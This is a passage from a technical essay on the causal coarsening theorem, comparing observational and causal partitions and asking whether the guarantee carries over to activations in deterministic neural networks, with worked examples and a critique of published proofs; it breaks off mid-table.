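# The Causal Coarsening Theorem and Its Genericity Assumption in Deterministic Neural Networks

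## What are observational and causal partitions, and how do they apply to a neural network?

The causal coarsening theorem is a result in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what. It applies to systems with many detailed states, such as all the pictures that could fall on an eye, and a later outcome that depends on them. The observational partition groups states that predict the same outcome, while the causal partition groups states that would produce the same outcome if somebody imposed them. According to the theorem, the observational partition almost never groups states that the causal partition separates. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) gave the first version, for images and the behaviour they trigger, in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*.

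Such a guarantee would be useful to researchers who study the inside of neural networks. A network computes a huge number of internal values in answering a question. Researchers can easily record these values and see which ones go along with which answers, but finding out which values the answer depends on takes far more work. If the theorem held inside a network, they could do most of that work using the recordings. Whether it holds depends on exactly what each sorting means.

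### Conditioning and intervening

A barometer's needle drops before rain, so P(rain | needle low) is high. The vertical bar means *conditioning*, or looking only at the occasions when the needle happened to be low. If somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down, the chance of rain doesn't change. Statisticians write the probability of rain after this push as P(rain | do(needle low)). The "do" marks an *intervention*, in which someone sets the variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to run as usual.

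The two quantities differ because air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain. A common cause like this is called a *confounder*. Chalupka and colleagues, who use the barometer as an example, point out that the needle does affect whether a person who looks at it packs an umbrella. So calling something "causal" only makes sense relative to an outcome. The outcome under study is the *target*, written T.

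Write I for the detailed state of the system, i for one particular value of it, and H for the confounder, with values h. Provided H takes in every common cause of I and T, the two quantities are:

P(T | i) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) · P(h | i)

P(T | do(i)) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) · P(h)

The two lines have the same first factor, the behaviour of the target for a given state and a given value of the confounder, and differ only in the weights. A low needle is evidence of low pressure, so conditioning on it puts most of the weight on low pressure. If somebody has pushed the needle, its position is no longer evidence about the pressure, so the pressures keep their ordinary weights. The two lines agree if the state carries no information about the confounder, or if the confounder makes no further difference to the target once the state is fixed.

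### Two ways of grouping states

A *micro-variable* is the detailed starting variable, such as all the pixels of an image. A *macro-variable* is a coarser variable that groups many micro-states into a few classes. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, gives El Niño as an example. A map of sea temperatures counts as El Niño when one region of the Pacific is more than 0.5°C warmer than normal, and many different maps meet that condition. The map constitutes El Niño, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing it.

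Every macro-variable corresponds to a *partition* of the micro-states, a division into non-overlapping cells that together cover every state. Most of the many possible partitions make poor causes. The standard example is total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL. If LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it, then setting total cholesterol to 200 has no definite effect, because the result depends on the mix. Eberhardt concludes from this case in *Causal Macro Variables* that states should be merged if and only if they have the same effect. Total cholesterol would be a good cause if LDL and HDL affected the heart in the same way.

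That rule gives the *causal partition*. Two micro-states i₁ and i₂ belong to the same cell exactly when

P(T = t | do(i₁)) = P(T = t | do(i₂)) for every value t of the target.

The *observational partition* has the same form without the "do". Here i₁ and i₂ share a cell exactly when

P(T = t | i₁) = P(T = t | i₂) for every value t.

The cells are called causal classes and observational classes. The macro-variable that takes a different value on each causal class contains all the causal information that the micro-variable has about the target, and nothing else. Chalupka and colleagues call this macro-variable the "visual cause" when the micro-variable is an image.

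One partition *refines* another if each of its cells lies wholly inside a cell of the other, and the other is then a *coarsening* of it. Counties refine countries, for example, but neither countries nor river basins refine the other, since many basins cross borders. The two definitions above don't guarantee that either the observational or the causal partition refines the other, so a theorem is needed to establish when one does.

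The idea of an observational partition comes from computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and prediction that dates from 1989. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group the possible histories of a process by the futures they predict and call the groups "causal states". They note that causality enters only in a very weak sense, and in the terms used here their causal states are observational classes. Chalupka and colleagues added interventions and confounding.

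### The bar images

Chalupka and colleagues explain the two partitions with a hypothetical experiment. Two hidden fair coins, H₁ and H₂, determine what kind of black-and-white picture appears. If H₁ is 1, the picture contains a vertical bar (a full column of black pixels) at a random position. If H₂ is 1, it contains a horizontal bar. The rest of the picture is random. The target T is 0 or 1 and could represent whether a certain neuron fires strongly within half a second of the picture appearing.

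A horizontal bar in the picture and H₁ both make T = 1 more likely, but H₁ acts on T directly, not through the picture. The vertical bar has no effect on T. In Chalupka's figures, the probability that T = 0 is as follows.

| Picture | Value of H₁ when the picture occurs naturally | P(T=0) when someone observes it | P(T=0) when someone imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0 | 1 | .83 |
| Vertical bar only | 1 | .66 | .83 |
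| Horizontal bar only | 0 | .33 | .17 |
| Both bars | 1 | 0 | .17 |

The third column has four different values, so there are four observational classes. In ordinary data, a vertical bar appears exactly when H₁ = 1, so anyone who sees the picture knows the coin's value, and the prediction for T depends on that value.

The last column comes from the second formula. Painting a vertical bar onto a picture does not affect H₁, which remains a fair coin whatever the picture shows. The probability of T = 0 is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × .66 = .83 for any picture without a horizontal bar, and ½ × .33 + ½ × 0, or about .17, for any picture with one. These two values define two causal classes. One merges the observational classes with no bars and with only a vertical bar, and the other merges the classes with only a horizontal bar and with both bars. The causal partition is thus a coarsening of the observational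 one.

So the horizontal bar is the cause, and the vertical bar is what Chalupka and colleagues call a "spurious correlate", a feature that separates observational classes within one causal class. In the table, the horizontal bar is more strongly correlated with T, although they describe the two bars as equally strong correlates. Averaged over the other bar, T = 0 occurs in about 17% of pictures with a horizontal bar and 83% of those without, compared with 33% and 67% for the vertical bar. But the vertical bar still predicts T well, and a classifier trained to predict T as accurately as possible would use it.

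The partitions record only which states belong together. They leave out the probabilities, which can differ between observation and intervention even where the grouping is the same. A picture with no bars *predicts* T = 0 with certainty, but showing somebody such a picture *produces* T = 0 only 83% of the time. Chalupka and colleagues give a more extreme case, an "image" that can only be all black or all white. With a confounder present, the two images will in general differ both in what they predict and in what they cause. Both partitions then have the same two cells, but the predicted probabilities are still wrong as estimates of the effects. Even someone who knew that the observational partition refined the causal one would have to run some experiments to learn the effects and which classes to merge.

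### The same partitions inside a network

A neural network takes an input encoded as numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from earlier ones, and the last layer gives the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers computed between the input and the output are called *activations*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats such a network as a deterministic causal model, in which every variable is a fixed function of the variables that feed into it. An intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant. In the version of this model in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the only randomness comes from drawing the input from a data distribution, so the input and the intervention together determine the activations and the output.

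Chalupka and colleagues wrote their definitions for pictures and the creatures that look at them, but the definitions need only a small extension to cover a neural network's activations. The micro-variable I becomes the activation vector of a chosen part of the network, such as a layer, a few neurons, or one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). The target T becomes the network's output, such as its answer to a yes-or-no question. The hidden common cause H becomes the input, which determines the activation and usually also affects the output by other paths.

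Write x for the input, g(x) for the activation that x produces, and f(x, i) for the output when the input is x and the chosen component has the value i. In an undisturbed run the output is f(x, g(x)). The two quantities then have a concrete meaning:

- P(T | i) is the distribution of f(x, i) over those inputs x that produce the activation i on their own.
- P(T | do(i)) is the distribution of f(x, i) over inputs x drawn from the whole data distribution, with i forced into the component every time.

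A small network can reproduce the bar-image example. Its input is two independent fair bits, p and q. The chosen component has two units, the first copying p and the second copying q. The output is a score equal to twice the second unit plus p. The network reads p directly from the input and ignores the first unit. In undisturbed runs, the activations (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) occur with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so there are four observational classes. If we instead force the component to (0,0) or (1,0) and feed in random inputs, the score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, because the second unit contributes 0 and the new input supplies its own p. Forcing the component to (0,1) or (1,1) gives 2 or 3 with equal probability, so there are two causal classes. Like the vertical bar, the first unit helps predict the score, but changing it has no effect on the score.

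The problem arises because p has a direct path to the output. A *bypass* is any path from input to output that does not run through the chosen activation, and without one the input cannot act as a confounder. If the chosen component is an entire layer of a network in which each layer feeds only the next, there is no bypass. Then f(x, i) depends only on i, so observing i and setting it have the same effect on the output, and the two partitions are identical. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) makes the same point about a model's inputs: conditioning and intervening coincide when one fixes all the inputs together, but may not when one fixes only some of them.

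In practice there is nearly always a bypass. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each attention head adds its result to a running total that also carries other information past the head, while other positions carry information about the rest of the text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose the activations at one layer predict refusal accurately. Earlier layers may encode another concept that affects those activations and, separately, the refusal. The prediction could then be just as accurate even if the activations had no influence on refusal, so P(refusal | activation) does not determine P(refusal | do(activation)).

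### Estimating the observational partition by prediction

To estimate the observational partition, a researcher runs the network on a large sample of data, saves each activation with the output that followed, and trains a simpler model to predict the output from the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the *tuned lens*, a method of this kind for language models. For each layer, the method fits a linear map plus a constant to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations. The fit minimizes the mismatch between the lens's token predictions and the model's final output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual way of scoring how far one probability distribution is from another.

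Many inputs can share the activation i and still lead to different final distributions, because of the bypass. A predictor given only i has to output one distribution for all of them, and the one with the lowest average divergence is the average of those final distributions. That average is P(T | i) if T is a token sampled from the model's output. Two activations therefore belong to the same observational class if an ideal predictor assigns them the same distribution. A real lens only approximates this ideal. A linear map may be too simple to follow the true pattern, and an activation vector with thousands of coordinates hardly ever recurs exactly, so the lens has to generalise from similar vectors.

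Most predictors that researchers train on activations target something other than the network's output. A *probe* is a classifier trained to read a property from the activations, usually a human label Y for the input, such as its sentiment or a word's part of speech. The probe estimates P(Y | i), and its partition groups activations by what they reveal about Y. Two activations may be equally strong evidence of a plural noun but occur with quite different network outputs. Barez and colleagues add that a layer can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. High accuracy on a human label is therefore not direct evidence about either of the partitions defined above, since both concern the network's output.

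A probe does estimate the right quantity when its label is that output. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes took activations from just before a language model began to write out its reasoning and predicted its eventual answer. On most tasks, their area under the ROC curve was above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is evidence about P(T | i). To learn about causes, the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that the probe had found. This flipped the answers much more often than pushes in unrelated directions did. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that one can observe in activations and information that the model causally uses, and relies on interventions to establish the second.

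### Estimating the causal partition by patching

*Activation patching* is the intervention that most closely matches do(i). It replaces an activation during a run with the value from another run and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including interchange intervention and causal tracing. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activation at one layer and position, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing its own activation there with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", the patched activation was enough to cause the change in that context.

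A run like this gives one sample of the effect of do(i), for one destination input, but the causal partition is defined by the whole distribution P(T | do(i)). To estimate that distribution, we save an activation i, draw many inputs at random from the data, run the network on each with i written into the chosen component, and tabulate the outputs. Repeating this for a second activation shows whether the two belong in the same causal class.

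Ordinary patching studies rarely do it this way. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, because a patch then shows where the model handles that difference. This is good advice for finding which part of a network does what, but it is too narrow for the causal partition, since an activation could have no effect on sentences about landmarks and a large effect on other sentences. They also warn that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used, and the same is true of both partitions. The formula for do(i) contains P(h), and the observational formula contains P(h | i), which depends on P(h), so changing the data distribution can change how a network's activations are grouped.

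### Why one partition might stand in for the other

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with brains, weather or economies. The obstacle to finding a network's causal partition is the number of interventions required.

Observation takes little compute because one undisturbed run yields a data point for every component. A patched run tests one activation value in one component against one input. Measuring the effect of each of 10,000 saved activations of a single attention head, averaged over 1,000 random inputs, therefore takes 10 million runs, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Joshi and colleagues mention that people often also have to label the outputs before anyone can say what changed.

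Now suppose the same 10,000 activations fall into 20 observational classes, and the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. All the activations in a class then have the same effect, so we can patch one representative of each class, which takes 20,000 runs, and merge the classes whose effects are equal. Eberhardt describes using the theorem in this way, learning the observational classes from data without experiments and then running a few experiments to test which of the distinctions are causal. In the bar-image example, a ten-by-ten grid of pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰ different images, about 10³⁰, and four experiments would cover them all.

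That calculation depends on the causal partition being a coarsening of the observational partition. If two activations in the same observational class have different effects, a researcher who patches only the first will wrongly assign its effect to the second, and could not detect the mistake from the observational data.

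## What does the theorem say, and how is it proved?

A *violation* is a pair of states in the same observational class that have different effects. Every version of the causal coarsening theorem is a claim that violations are rare. The versions differ in which facts about the system one holds fixed when counting violations, and the choice matters because the first published version was false.

### The theorem of 2015

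"Rare" here means having *Lebesgue measure zero*. A model with finitely many states is a list of probabilities, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each free probability. A set of models has measure zero if it takes up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. "Almost all" models means all except a set of measure zero. There can be infinitely many exceptions, but a point drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has probability zero of being one.

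In the 2015 version of their paper, Chalupka and colleagues state that, for any observational partition, almost all models with that partition have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it. They state the same theorem in a December 2014 draft, where they add that the exceptions are "extremely rare" whatever the observational partition.

Their appendix begins with an easier result, the Auxiliary Theorem, which holds nothing fixed. Among all models, those with a violation have measure zero. This is correct but nearly empty, because two states almost never have exactly the same P(T | i), just as two real numbers drawn at random are almost never equal. In almost every model, each state therefore has an observational class to itself, and a class with one member can't contain a violation. A researcher with 10,000 activations would have 10,000 classes and would save no experiments. Chalupka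 points out in his thesis that to save any effort, the theorem has to cover observational partitions that already group states together. The 2015 theorem was meant to do that by holding such a partition fixed.

### The error

Chalupka's thesis, completed a year later, contains a different theorem. In the thesis, Chalupka thanks Jiji Zhang for pointing out an error in the earlier version, and adds that without Zhang's review the main theorem "would likely still be wrong". The three collaborators also thanked an anonymous reviewer in print for finding an error in the original. Neither note describes the error, but a small example shows what it probably was.

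Suppose the confounder is a fair coin and there are only two states, i and j. State i occurs on 75% of heads and 25% of tails, and j occurs the rest of the time. Seeing i therefore makes heads 75% likely, and seeing j makes heads 25% likely. Let T = 0 have probability .6 when i occurs with heads and .2 when i occurs with tails. Then:

P(T=0 | i) = .75 × .6 + .25 × .2 = .5

P(T=0 | do(i)) = .5 × .6 + .5 × .2 = .4

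Now require j to be in the same observational class, so that P(T=0 | j) is also .5. Write x for the probability of T = 0 when j occurs with heads. The probability with tails then has to be (2 − x)/3 to keep the average at .5, and x can still be anything from 0 to 1. The effect of imposing j is

P(T=0 | do(j)) = ½x + ½(2 − x)/3 = (1 + x)/3.

This ranges from .33 to .67 as x varies and equals .4 only when x = .2, so every other value of x gives a violation. Among the models with this observational partition, then, the ones that *satisfy* the theorem's conclusion have measure zero.

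The same thing happens with any confounder that has at least two values. Putting j in the same observational class as i imposes one equation on the probabilities for j and leaves the rest free. The effect of j varies with those free probabilities unless j carries no information about the confounder. The 2015 theorem therefore holds only when every state has its own class, in which case it is useless.

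The proof goes wrong at the step from the Auxiliary Theorem to the main one. To hold the observational partition fixed, Chalupka and colleagues take each state that has to tie with another (the two have equal P(T | i)) and solve the equation for the tie to express one probability in terms of the others. They then write that the rest follows as in the Auxiliary Theorem. But the proof of the Auxiliary Theorem relies on ties being rare, since a violation requires one. Here every model under consideration has the tie by construction, so a violation only requires that two effects differ, which is nearly always true of two numbers that are free to vary.

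### The corrected theorem

In the corrected version, Chalupka holds two other partitions fixed. One is the causal partition. The other is the *confounding partition*, which puts i₁ and i₂ in the same class exactly when

P(i₁ | h) = P(i₂ | h) for every value h of the confounder.

In words, the two states are equally common under every condition. The corrected theorem is about all the models over discrete variables that have a given causal partition and a given confounding partition. According to it, the ones whose causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational partition form a set of measure zero.

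The thesis misprints this statement, though the proof uses the correct confounding partition. The statement labels that partition with P(T | I), but Chalupka's definition a page earlier uses P(I | H). Grouping states by P(T | I) gives the observational partition. Read literally, the theorem would therefore fix both the observational and the causal partition in advance, which would already settle whether one coarsens the other.

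Why these two? They allow for ties that have a good reason to exist. Suppose that i₁ and i₂ have the same P(T | h, i) for every h, and also the same P(i | h) for every h. Every term in the formulas for observing and imposing is then the same for both states, so they predict the same thing and have the same effect. Two pictures that differ only in where the horizontal bar sits are a pair like this. (The second condition is slightly stronger than necessary. If i₁ were twice as common as i₂ under every h, the two would still be equally good evidence about h, and the tie would still hold.)

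We can call such a tie *structural*. A structural tie can't cause a violation, because the effects are equal too. A violation requires different probabilities that happen to average out to the same prediction. The corrected theorem allows any number of structural ties and rules out, up to measure zero, the accidental ties that would cause a violation.

Eberhardt's slides list the theorem's assumptions as multinomial distributions, no causal feedback and, in brackets, a "technical assumption about the nature of confounding". Without the last assumption, the theorem is either empty or false.

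### Three small models

The appendix to the 2015 paper contains three models that help in following the proof. In each, the confounder H and the target T have two values, and the micro-variable has states 0, 1 and 2. All three models have the same P(i | h) and a .4572 probability that H = 0. They differ only in P(T | h, i). Chalupka and colleagues give these probabilities, and the values below follow from the formulas for observing and imposing. The names are only for reference.

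| Model | P(T=0) on observing states 0, 1, 2 | P(T=0) on imposing states 0, 1, 2 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | .125, .067, .364 | .125, .125, .287 | The causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one |
| Reversed | .228, .228, .364 | .230, .455, .287 | The observational partition is a coarsening of the causal one |
| Crossed | .125, .067, .067 | .125, .125, .085 | Neither is a coarsening of the other |

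The reversed model contains a serious violation. States 0 and 1 give the same prediction, but imposing state 1 makes T = 0 about twice as likely as imposing state 0 does. In the crossed model, the violation is between states 1 and 2, and the gap is smaller.

Chalupka and colleagues write that, having fixed the observational partition of the reversed model, they had to tweak its parameters carefully to get the causal partition they wanted. By the argument above, though, the tuning was needed for the tie between states 0 and 1. Once that tie was in place, almost any choice of the remaining numbers should have given three different effects.

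### The proof

Chalupka takes T to be binary and describes a model by three sets of parameters:

- α(h, i) = P(T=0 | h, i), the behaviour of the target
- β(i, h) = P(i | h), how common each state is under each value of the confounder
- γ(h) = P(h), how common each value of the confounder is

With K values of the confounder and N states, there are KN free α's, K(N − 1) free β's and K − 1 free γ's. Each of the small models above is thus a point in a space of 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 dimensions. In this notation,

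P(T=0 | i) = Σ_h α(h, i) β(i, h) γ(h) / Σ_h β(i, h) γ(h)

P(T=0 | do(i)) = Σ_h α(h, i) γ(h).

The plan is to fix α and β, vary only γ, and show that almost no γ produces a violation. The published argument for the 2015 version varied β instead.

**The lemma on P(h).** Holding α fixed doesn't quite hold the causal partition fixed, because the effects also depend on γ. Chalupka first shows that this rarely matters. Two states have the same effect when

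Σ_h γ(h) [α(h, i₁) − α(h, i₂)] = 0.

If the two states have the same α for every h, the equation always holds. If they differ for some h, the equation is a linear constraint on γ that some choices of γ violate, so it holds only on a set of measure zero. So for almost every γ, two states share a causal class only if they affect the target in the same way under every condition.

The aligned model is one of the exceptions, even though it agrees with the theorem. For state 0, the probability of T = 0 is .13 with H = 0 and .12 with H = 1. For state 1, it is .233 with H = 0 and .0332 with H = 1. The target's probabilities differ considerably between the two states, and the states' effects match only by coincidence, because P(H = 0) is about .457.

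**The equation for a tie.** Now take two states with different effects and ask when their predictions are equal. Setting the two fractions equal and multiplying out gives

Σ_k Σ_l γ(k) γ(l) [β(i₂, k) β(i₁, l) α(l, i₁) − β(i₁, k) β(i₂, l) α(l, i₂)] = 0,

where k and l both run over the values of the confounder. With α and β fixed, everything in the square brackets is a number, and the whole expression is a quadratic polynomial in γ. (Just after stating the theorem, Chalupka writes a simpler condition for a tie, but it wrongly drops the factors P(i) and P(h). The proof keeps them.)

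For states 0 and 1 of the reversed model, with g standing for P(H = 0), the equation comes to approximately

.0230g² − .0930g + .0377 = 0.

It has one solution between 0 and 1, at about g = .457, the value in the appendix. If we instead make H a fair coin and change nothing else, the two predictions differ, at .219 and .248, and the violation disappears.

**Okamoto's lemma.** A quadratic in one variable has at most two roots unless all its coefficients are zero. More generally, a polynomial in any number of variables is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Chalupka takes this fact from a 1973 paper by the statistician Masashi Okamoto. If the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, its roots may form curves or surfaces, but they have zero volume. So to show that ties are rare, it is enough to find one γ for which the tie equation fails.

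This step is the weakest in the published proof and needs repair. Chalupka starts with all values of h equally likely. If the tie equation fails there, he has the distribution he needs. If it holds, he picks one positive and one negative bracket from the sum and moves a little probability from a value of h that goes with the negative bracket to one that goes with the positive bracket. He writes that the equation is then guaranteed to fail.

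He asserts the guarantee without deriving it, and it is not true in general. Let the confounder have three values, let i₁ and i₂ be equally common under each, and let their α's differ by .1, .1 and −.2. Apart from a constant factor, the tie equation reduces to

.1γ(1) + .1γ(2) − .2γ(3) = 0.

The equation holds when all three values are equally likely. It still holds if we move probability from the second value to the first, as Chalupka's recipe permits.

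A different choice of γ fixes the argument. Put all the probability on one value h for which the two α's differ. The polynomial then equals

β(i₁, h) β(i₂, h) [α(h, i₁) − α(h, i₂)],

which is not zero provided that both states can occur under that h. If every β is greater than zero, such an h always exists, and the theorem goes through.

If some β's are zero, the step can fail for every choice of γ's. Suppose i₁ occurs only when h = 1 and i₂ only when h = 2. Then P(T=0 | i₁) = α(1, i₁) and P(T=0 | i₂) = α(2, i₂), which do not depend on the γ's. If those two α's are equal, the tie holds however different the effects are. The bar images have zeros of this kind, because a vertical bar appears only when the first coin shows 1. If Chalupka and colleagues had used .5 in place of both .66 and .33, pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar would predict T = 0 equally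 well, but their effects would differ by .5. Both facts would hold whatever the bias of the coins.

So far α and β have been fixed. There are only finitely many pairs of states, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero, so for almost every γ no pair is a violation. Chalupka then integrates over all the α's and β's that fit the two fixed partitions. By Fubini's theorem, the volume of a set is the integral of the volumes of its slices. Almost every slice here has volume zero, so the full set of violations does too. Slices where some β is zero can be exceptions, as above, but those β's have measure zero.

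The integral proves nothing by itself if the fixed partitions group any states together. Models that fit such partitions must satisfy exact equalities, such as α(h, i₁) = α(h, i₂), so they have zero volume in the full parameter space. The integral would therefore be zero even if every one of these models contained a violation.

The theorem's substantive claim is about the slices, in which α and β are fixed and γ varies. If all states in a causal class have the same α's, all states in a confounding class have the same β's, and no β is zero, then almost every γ yields a causal partition that is a coarsening of the observational one. To recover a meaningful volume, one can treat each class's shared values as a single set of parameters and measure in that smaller space.

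### Which equalities count as coincidences?

The corrected theorem treats some exact equalities as normal and others as coincidences. Chalupka writes that the method assumes away cases where an observational class arises from a "coincidental" combination of parameters, and concedes that this is not coincidence in the standard measure-theoretic sense. Two equal parameters are exactly as improbable by that standard as parameters that satisfy some more complicated equation, because both cases have measure zero.

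His defence is that the theory assumes causal macro-variables exist in nature. If a neuron responds to horizontal bars regardless of their position, then thousands of pictures share the same P(T | h, i) because of how the neuron works, not by accident. An equation that mixes α's, β's and γ's without any of them being equal has no such explanation.

This is reasonable, but the concession is, if anything, too small. An accidental tie between two states requires one equation to hold. A structural tie requires 2K, because the α's and the β's must both be equal for each of the K values of the confounder. Both sets of models have zero volume, but the set with accidental ties is far larger, as a surface is larger than a line. This difference is also why the 2015 theorem's conclusion was backwards. It covered all models with a given set of ties, and in nearly all of those the ties are accidental.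 The corrected theorem reaches the opposite conclusion by imposing the structural ties at the start.

A researcher who finds two states in the same observational class can't tell from the class alone whether the grouping reflects a real macro-variable. The theorem justifies inferring that the states have equal effects only if the researcher already has reason to think the grouping does. I think the whole method depends more on this premise than on the measure theory.

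### Later versions

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the theorem to detailed outcomes. In its simulated experiment, the cause is an image and the outcome is the activity of 100 neurons. One kind of bar in the image tends to make the neurons pulse together, and the other tends to set off a 30-hertz rhythm. Outcomes are now grouped into classes too. Two outcomes belong to the same causal class if they are equally likely under every imposed image, and to the same observational class if they are equally likely after every observed image. According to the theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, for both images and outcomes.

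This paper does not include the correction. Its theorem holds the observational partitions fixed, as in 2015. For the causes, Chalupka and colleagues cite the earlier proof, and for the effects they repeat the step of solving for one probability per tie, so both halves contain the same error. The simulation couldn't have revealed it, because the simulated system has no confounder and the two partitions coincide.

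Chalupka's thesis contains a corrected two-sided theorem, but its statement has the same misprint. The algebra is easier on the effect side because both outcomes follow the same state i, so the factor 1/P(i) cancels and the tie equation is linear in γ.

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) extends the theorem to continuous outcomes such as income, which are common in social science. The theorem requires discrete variables, so the paper divides the outcome's range into bins. Two states share an observational class if observing either one gives the same probability for every bin, and a causal class if imposing either one does. Each bin has its own tie equation, and a violation must satisfy all of them, so the original proof still applies.

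This version uses the corrected theorem, with the confounding partition written properly, but it repeats the faulty step. Huang and colleagues move a specific amount of probability, half of one value's share, and choose the two values by a slightly different rule. This rule works for the three-valued example above, but not in every case. If two values of the confounder have the same α's and the same β's for both states, the rule can still permit moving probability from one to the other, which changes nothing. The same repair works if no β is zero. Their informal summary wrongly describes the causal partition as a refinement of the observational one, but the formal theorem states the relation correctly.

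The extension to continuous variables covers only the outcome, which binning makes discrete. The proof still sums over a finite set of confounder values and uses P(X = x | Z = z), the probability of one exact micro-state, which is zero if the micro-state varies continuously. To cover continuous micro-states, the extension would have to divide them up as well.

Binning can also hide distinctions in practice. Huang and colleagues tried binning on data from the National Supported Work programme, a job-training experiment. Without bins, clustering the data into four groups had produced one group containing only people who had not received the training. They repeated the analysis with 13 numbers of bins, from 10 to 435, and recovered such a group only twice, with 218 and 435 bins. They attribute some of this to randomness in the algorithm and think that more bins make such a group more likely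 to appear.

In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) object to a different feature of the theory, its requirement that probabilities be exactly equal. In their example, smokers of Marlboro have a .026 probability of dying before fifty and smokers of other brands .024. The causal partition separates the two groups, although the difference is unimportant for most purposes. Kinney and Watson propose grouping states by their expected value to a particular agent, and they prove a coarsening theorem for the new groups by the same method.

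However, they restate the original theorem without holding either partition fixed, and they state their own theorem the same way. Both theorems then have the form of the Auxiliary Theorem, which is true but gives no reason to trust an observational class with more than one member. They add in a footnote that results of this kind matter only to someone who accepts Lebesgue measure as the right distribution over possible models.

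In Kinney and Watson's simulation, the original method merges two values of a cause that have different effects. Two fair coins, Z₁ and Z₂, determine the cause C, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and Z₁ also affects the outcome E directly. Kinney and Watson chose the parameters so that C = −1 and C = 1 predict exactly the same distribution over E. The method therefore merges these values, and the paper presents the merged class as its correct output. But under their equation for E, the probability that E = −1 is about .19 when C is set to −1 and about .32 when C is set to 1.

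The pair is therefore a violation, though Kinney and Watson don't remark on it. Changing the odds of the coins would not have exposed it. C = −1 occurs only when Z₁ is 0, and C = 1 only when Z₁ is 1, so each prediction depends on a single value of the confounder, whatever the odds.

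## Why does the guarantee not cover a deterministic network?

The repaired proof requires every β to be positive, but some are zero in Kinney and Watson's example. In a deterministic network, the confounder is the input, and each input produces exactly one activation, so every β is 0 or 1, and most are 0.

Deterministic networks take up no volume in the space of models that the theorem describes. With three possible inputs and three possible activations, the β's form a six-dimensional space, and the deterministic networks are 27 isolated points in it. The theorem guarantees its conclusion only for almost all models, so the conclusion could fail at all 27 points, and we have to redo the calculation there.

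### When two activations predict the same output

Chalupka doesn't work out the deterministic case, but his tie equation covers it once we put in the right β's. (A computer stores numbers to finite precision, so inputs and activations are discrete, as the theorem requires.) Let i and j be two activations that both occur, and call the set of inputs that produce an activation its *fibre*. Then β(i, h) is 1 if the input h is in the fibre of i, and 0 if it isn't. Each term of the tie equation contains a product of two β's, which is 1 only when one input comes from the fibre of i and the other from the fibre of j. All other terms vanish, leaving

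Σ_l Σ_k γ(l) γ(k) [α(l, i) − α(k, j)] = 0,

where l runs over the fibre of i and k over the fibre of j. As before, the γ's are the probabilities of the inputs and the α's the probabilities that T = 0.

Since l produces i by itself, α(l, i) describes an undisturbed run, and so does α(k, j). The tie equation contains only these α's. The effect of imposing i averages α(h, i) over all inputs h, most of which lie outside the fibre of i, so their α's describe patched runs. A tie does not restrict the α's from patched runs, so two activations can predict the same output whatever values those α's take, even though they help determine the activations' effects.

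No input belongs to both fibres, so each pair (l, k) contributes its own product γ(l)γ(k), and the sum is zero for every input distribution only if every bracket is zero. This happens exactly when all the inputs in both fibres give the same output, which we can call a *unanimous* tie. The general proof avoids such ties by putting all the probability on a confounder value under which both states can occur. A deterministic network has no such value, because each input produces only one activation.

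Any other tie depends on the input distribution. Suppose that i comes from inputs 1 and 2, with outputs 0 and 1, and that j comes from inputs 3 and 4, also with outputs 0 and 1. The two activations tie only if γ(1)/γ(2) = γ(3)/γ(4), which almost no distribution satisfies. (A data set that counts each example once satisfies it quite often, though, since one example out of two is the same fraction as two out of four.)

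Unanimous ties arise because the network has few possible outputs. If it outputs only yes or no and every input has its own activation, 10,000 activations fall into at most two observational classes, however the network uses them. Chalupka offers two explanations for an observational class with several members, and neither fits these ties. They are not structural, because structural ties require two states to be equally common under every value of the confounder, and an input that produces i never produces j. They are also not coincidences, because they persist under every input distribution.

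### A network with three inputs

A small network shows the failure. Its input h is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and its activation is a = h. The bypass carries

m(h) = relu(h − 1) − 2 relu(h − 2),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For the three inputs, m is 0, 1 and 0. The network outputs T = 1 if the score a − 1 − m(h) is above 0.5, and T = 0 if not.

When the network runs undisturbed, the scores are 0, 0 and 2, so the outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The activations a = 1 and a = 2 both predict T = 0 with certainty, so they share an observational class. The table gives the output for all nine combinations of activation and input, with the undisturbed runs in bold.

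| Activation | Input 1 (m = 0) | Input 2 (m = 1) | Input 3 (m = 0) | P(T=1) when someone imposes the activation |
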